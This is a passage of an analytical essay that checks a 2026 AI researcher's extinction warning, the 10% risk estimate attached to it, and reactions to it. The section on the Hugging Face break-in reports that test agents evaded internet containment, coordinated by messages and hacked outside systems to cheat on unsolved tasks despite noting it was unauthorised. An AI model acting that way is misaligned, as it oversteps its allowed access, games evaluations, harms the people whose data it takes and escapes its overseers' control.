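2. **What would waiting a week cost?** If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, about 1 in 5,000 falls in any given week. One private person can change only a minute part of that, so taking a week to check costs almost nothing. A week could matter much more to an official who can stop a dangerous release.
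3. **Which steps are cheap and reversible?** Take those first, while checking whether the expensive ones are justified.
4. **Which future observation would change your mind, and what would you do then?** Write it down with a date, before the result is known.

The first and last questions would have helped in 1976. *Reflections*, a National Academies chapter by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, describes how David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control, presented the swine flu programme as a single decision to make within two weeks. Only the order to start making vaccine was that urgent. President Ford could have postponed the decision to vaccinate everyone until there was a second outbreak.

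Delay was also risky. In 1957 flu had spread before most of the vaccine reached anyone, and Sencer feared a repeat. But sceptical state officials later said that if they already had the vaccine, they could have planned and finished vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. The advisory committee never openly discussed storing the vaccine. One member, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the committee change course, but it never answered. So when the summer passed without an outbreak, Ford had no agreed reason to stop.

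### A voter, a journalist and a career change

Suppose a candidate wants to halt AI development, saying that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within months. That timing is a forecast, and the voter has no reason to decide before polling day. A vote also affects taxes and schools and lasts until the next election, while a letter to a representative takes a few minutes and can support a single measure. A voter who can't tell whether the probability of a takeover is 1% or 10% may reasonably support outside testing now and leave open the question of a ban. The voter could plan to support stricter limits if evaluators find that agents can spread between well-defended networks without help, and oppose them if repeated tests over the next year find that they can't.

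Journalists have a shorter deadline because competitors may publish first. In September, Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had given no proof, no examples of negligence and no proposal the public could act on. An arts reporter had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

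Forlini was right to ask for evidence, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it has no remedy. Former employees may also be legally barred from publishing internal documents, so the absence of documents is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A reporter can publish on the first day that Coxon said this and that he gave no examples. Because the danger he described was years away, the reporter can wait a week for his former employers' reply and for other witnesses before publishing the accusation that they acted irresponsibly. Corrections rarely reach everyone who read the first version, so a false accusation can only be partly undone. E-mails showing that managers had overruled a specific safety warning would justify a much stronger story.

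For a teacher who wants to quit and work on AI safety, the useful dates are when applications close and when their savings would run out, rather than the date of a possible disaster, even if they may feel that every month counts. Before resigning, the teacher can take an evening course, try a small project, talk to people who do the work and apply for jobs. Unpaid leave costs more, but the teacher can still return to the job afterward.

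The threshold rule is hard to apply here because nobody can measure how much one extra person would reduce the risk. The teacher can more easily ask whether they would still be content with the new career if the danger turned out to be small, and whether somebody experienced thinks they would be good at it. They might decide to stay if six months of part-time work produced nothing a specialist found useful, or if strong evidence emerged that the risk was lower. A job offer and a year's savings would make leaving much safer.

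## One warning checked from start to finish

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His seven posts drew more than 100 million views within days. They contain a report about other people's beliefs, a forecast, an accusation and a demand. The evidence for each is different, so a reader can accept some and doubt others.

### What Coxon wrote

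Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire "real power and resources". He also wrote that the people building them sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

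Coxon also said why he thinks these people keep building. Many at OpenAI, he said, have not taken in how much is at stake. He said Anthropic's staff have, but they expect nobody else to act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. He called this a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its office chat). He was hopeful that American labs could agree on a slower pace, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

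The thread comes down to four statements, each with something missing.

1. The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon didn't say how many of them believe it.
2. AI could in fact do this. The event is clear, and the deadline is the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how you count decades. He gave no probability and didn't describe how the deaths would happen.
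3. Neither company is acting responsibly. He gave no example and no standard of responsibility.
4. AI companies should slow down, and a temporary ban may be necessary. He didn't say who would impose the ban or what would end it.

Coxon evidently believes that AI could kill everyone. He reported this belief without saying he held it, but he also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous.

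Some journalists weakened Coxon's claim and others strengthened it, so people who argue with their versions are arguing with something he didn't write. A news report in Fortune was more cautious than Coxon, saying that "some" people in AI development believe AI could threaten human life by then. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, wrote that Coxon believes AI "is dooming us all", which drops his "could". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, changed "could" to "a good chance".

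### How a 10% chance acquired the date 2030

The best-known number in the story comes from a reply by Evan Hubinger, not the thread itself. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his own estimate, ">10% within the next decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the reply in full.

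Some writers attached Hubinger's probability to Coxon's deadline. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger accurately but a few sentences later describes the figure as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, also quotes him correctly but summarises his estimate as "over 10% this decade".

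| | Coxon's thread | Hubinger's reply | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | "The people building AI" | Hubinger's own | Hubinger's |
| Probability | None | More than 10% | More than 10% |
| Deadline | End of 2029 or 2030 | About September 2036 | 2030 |

The mistake is easy to make, because "by the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" sound alike and Hubinger was endorsing Coxon. Shendruk was attacking the number, so she had no obvious reason to make it more frightening.

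Moving the deadline to 2030 while keeping the 10% more than doubles the yearly risk. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction is about 3.4% by the end of 2029 and 4.4% by the end of 2030. This calculation can't give Hubinger's own figure for 2030, because he gave only a lower limit and didn't say how the risk is spread over the years.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) gives the right date and stays fairly close to the thread when it refers to AI's "potential for human extinction by 2030". But its headline adds the words "Code Red", which don't appear in any of the seven posts.

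### What Coxon was in a position to know

Coxon helped train models, so he is a good witness to how the two companies build them and to what colleagues told him. His job gave him less insight into alignment research and no special knowledge of whether an AI could carry out an attack that killed everyone.

Accounts differ on how long he worked at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it was four months. Tenbarge puts it at about six weeks, or a few months at most. The blogger paddo accepts four months but also repeats a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. A dated contract would settle it. In every account, he spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

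His short stay weakens his accusation against Anthropic, because a few weeks or months is not long to judge how a company behaves under pressure. It weakens his report of what the staff believe less, because a newcomer can learn that quickly. It is irrelevant to whether AI could kill everyone.

The interview with Axios weakens the accusation further. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would force it to "cut corners" in the future. That is much milder than "Neither company is acting responsibly." He may mean that racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible in itself, however careful the staff are. Stanciuc reads him in roughly this way, noting that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure, but not fake. But readers who took the thread as saying he had witnessed misconduct at Anthropic were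 mistaken.

Coxon also told Axios that employees' first shares vest after six months and that he left two months before then. This is some evidence of sincerity, though we don't know what the shares would have been worth. It also means he can't have been trying to raise the value of his Anthropic shares, because he had none. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but a ban on improving models would probably lower their price. He might gain in other ways, such as attention or a career in campaigning, although he said he was leaving the industry.

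Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. According to paddo, the story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon had also told advocacy groups that morning and asked for their help. Briefing people in advance isn't evidence for or against any of the four statements.

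### What his colleagues confirmed

Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". According to paddo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", and two safety employees there said the labs should slow down.

This is strong evidence that some people building AI think it could kill everyone. Hubinger knows what he believes, and he said it under his own name while working for Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of the company's share sale. But influential people had been giving similar figures for years. Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

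The reaction to the thread might also have influenced the colleagues. Lichtenberg mentions the "availability cascade", a term that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a belief that seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade could explain some of the public alarm, but it explains Hubinger's reply less well, because he posted it within about a day and it agrees with what others in the field had said long before.

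It is unclear how widespread the belief is. Lambert, who disagrees with it, thinks a substantial group of employees at frontier labs hold it, but isn't sure they are a majority. More than 1,100 employees signed the July letter about pacing AI development, but a person could sign it without expecting extinction. None of the replies clearly confirms Coxon's date. Hubinger's sentence about what "we" believe has no deadline, and his own estimate extends to 2036.

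Hubinger didn't endorse everything in the thread either. He wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", which seems to conflict with the charge that it is acting irresponsibly. He also admitted that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. This admission deserves considerable weight because he leads that work and had little reason to exaggerate its failings.

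The replies are much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton are colleagues at a company that attracts people who worry about AI. Lambert describes the mood at the labs as a "religious energy" that distorts how their staff see technical progress. He also concedes that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have been "right again and again" about what it would be able to do, but that record doesn't cover human extinction.

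### The break-in at Hugging Face

Coxon cited one event, the attack on Hugging Face, which he called a warning shot. He used it to argue that agreements between American labs had become more feasible. He did not present it as proof that AI could kill everyone, though many readers have treated it that way.

The main facts are well established. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own models four days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. The agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, found a way to exchange messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

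OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents looked for solutions on other companies' computers. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the marking was stricter, so they carried on with the attack and gained nothing. At least one agent noted that their actions were arguably unauthorised.

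OpenAI's handling of the tests was poor. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI published these failures itself, which makes the reports more credible because the failures reflect badly on the company.

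METR and Redwood Research wrote a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. Outside researchers have therefore checked the days around the attack, while the account of the earlier warnings and the later clean-up depends mostly on OpenAI. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its findings.

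Writers who accept these facts still draw different conclusions. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. Lambert finds some comfort in the fact that the agents were still pursuing the task people had given them. A reader replied under his article that this is not much comfort when the agents knew the attack was out of bounds, and added that OpenAI had never meant them to work together.

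The reader has the stronger argument. The attack shows that current agents can do serious, unauthorised things that nobody wants, and that a leading company can take days to notice. It also makes two of Joseph Carlsmith's six steps to disaster more plausible: that useful AI will be hard to align, and that misaligned systems will take access they were not given.

The July attack provides much less evidence about the later steps. By Amodei's account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step requires more than $1 trillion of damage. OpenAI found no plan to harm people, and the agents sometimes got in each other's way. Once the company understood what was happening, it could stop the tests and lock the main model away. A much more capable group of agents might be harder to stop, but this attack can't show how much harder, or whether they would go on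 to kill anyone.

### Could it happen by the end of the decade?

Coxon's forecast has a date and a clear criterion, but no probability. He wrote only that it "could" happen, so humanity's survival to 2031 wouldn't prove him wrong. He also left out the conditions. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after the thread appeared, was more precise about them. According to Axios, he wrote that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. A critic can dispute whether anyone will build superintelligence, whether alignment will improve first, or what would follow a loss of control.

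The argument for an early date depends largely on AI speeding up its own development. Lambert objects that people still have to make many decisions when building a model, such as how to divide up computing power. He also thinks AI's gains in mathematics and programming won't carry over to intuition and creativity. He therefore expects AI to improve itself with diminishing returns, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, which could be either the beginning of a runaway process or a large boost that levels off.

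Earlier warnings give some reason for doubt. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That engineer was wrong, but one unnamed person's mistake is weak evidence about Coxon. Newport's title also shows how much a retelling can distort a claim, because Hubinger was describing a danger and Anthropic threatened nobody.

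Nobody has shown either that AI is likely to kill everyone by 2030 or that the chance is negligible. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Like Coxon, he gives no number, so his forecast is just as hard to score.

### Where Amodei agreed and where he didn't

Five days after the thread, according to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". It isn't clear from the quote which of Coxon's statements he meant, so anyone relying on it would need to find the interview. Amodei's essay of 12 September is a better guide. In it he shares the worries about self-improvement and Hugging Face, and accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

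Coxon and Amodei disagree about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be needed, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei also argued that if careful companies don't build AI, they leave it to authoritarian governments. Coxon had described almost the same reasoning, that others can't be trusted to act responsibly, as the trap Anthropic's staff are in.

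They also disagree about who should decide. Coxon objects to private companies making this choice. Amodei's agreement looks to paddo like a way of staying in charge. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic takes only the first of Amodei's three steps, letting in outside evaluators, on its own. The second needs other companies and government support, and the third needs an agreement between countries. Karpf has a stronger version of the complaint. He agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

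So Amodei's reply supports the case for slowing down but not the case for a ban. Whether a ban would work depends on facts about rival companies and countries that neither man can be sure of.

### Checking the dismissals

Tenbarge's subtitle, "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", contains at least three claims: that people coordinated the message, that billionaires were behind it, and that they did it for profit. The coordination with the press is real. To show that somebody paid for the thread, a critic would need to identify the payer and a payment connected with it. Sceptics have pointed to the funding of fellowships in AI safety, but paddo calls those claims thin and says nobody has answered them. A fellowship isn't payment for a resignation, though an answer would still be useful.

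Profit is also an odd motive for a thread that suggests banning work to improve the product. Lambert, who thinks the talk of extinction has been very bad for the field, concludes that this was "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He believes that Coxon acted in good faith and that nobody involved expected the thread to spread so far. If evidence of a payment did emerge, readers would have reason to trust Coxon less, but they would still have to explain why Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed with him.

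Tenbarge is right that Coxon never said how AI would kill everyone. But Tenbarge also calls the industry's apocalyptic claims "based on literally nothing", which is no longer fair after the Hugging Face attack.

Shendruk is right that Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, not a measurement. She goes too far when she says that studies show experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. Experts are often poor forecasters, according to the survey she quotes, but that doesn't mean other people forecast just as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, specialists did far better than the educated public on the questions resolved so far, though none of those was about extinction. Shendruk also notes that every religious prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. Anyone alive to check would find the same, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to record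 it.

Some dismissals can't be traced. In September, a remark was circulating in which Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, supposedly called the thread "outlandish". The blogger paddo looked for the original, couldn't find it, and left the remark out of the argument.

### Verdicts

| Statement | Best evidence | Verdict in December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Hubinger, Marks and Benton, under their own names | Well supported; how many is unknown | An anonymous staff survey with a high response rate |
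| They believe it could happen by the end of the decade | Coxon's own report | Plausible, but weakly supported | The same survey, if it asked for dates |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Hugging Face for misalignment; signs of faster progress | Neither shown nor ruled out; Coxon gave no probability | Up: agents that evade determined efforts to stop them. Down: repeated outside tests in which stronger models stay within limits |
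| OpenAI is not acting responsibly | Its own report of missed warnings | Supported for its testing in the summer of 2026 | Evidence from outside evaluators that it has fixed the failures |
| Anthropic is not acting responsibly | Its models' own break-ins during tests; Hubinger's admission that it has no plan yet | Disputed; Coxon saw no compromise on safety there | Documents or witnesses showing that managers overruled safety staff |
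| AI companies should slow down, with a ban if necessary | Amodei and others inside the labs support slowing down | A value judgement; much less support for a ban | Evidence on whether rivals would comply and what the extra time would achieve |
| Hubinger gave a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 | None; he wrote "within the next decade" | False | A statement from him with that date |
| The thread was part of a paid campaign | Press coordination; claims about fellowships | Coordination supported, payment unproven | A record of a payment connected with the thread |
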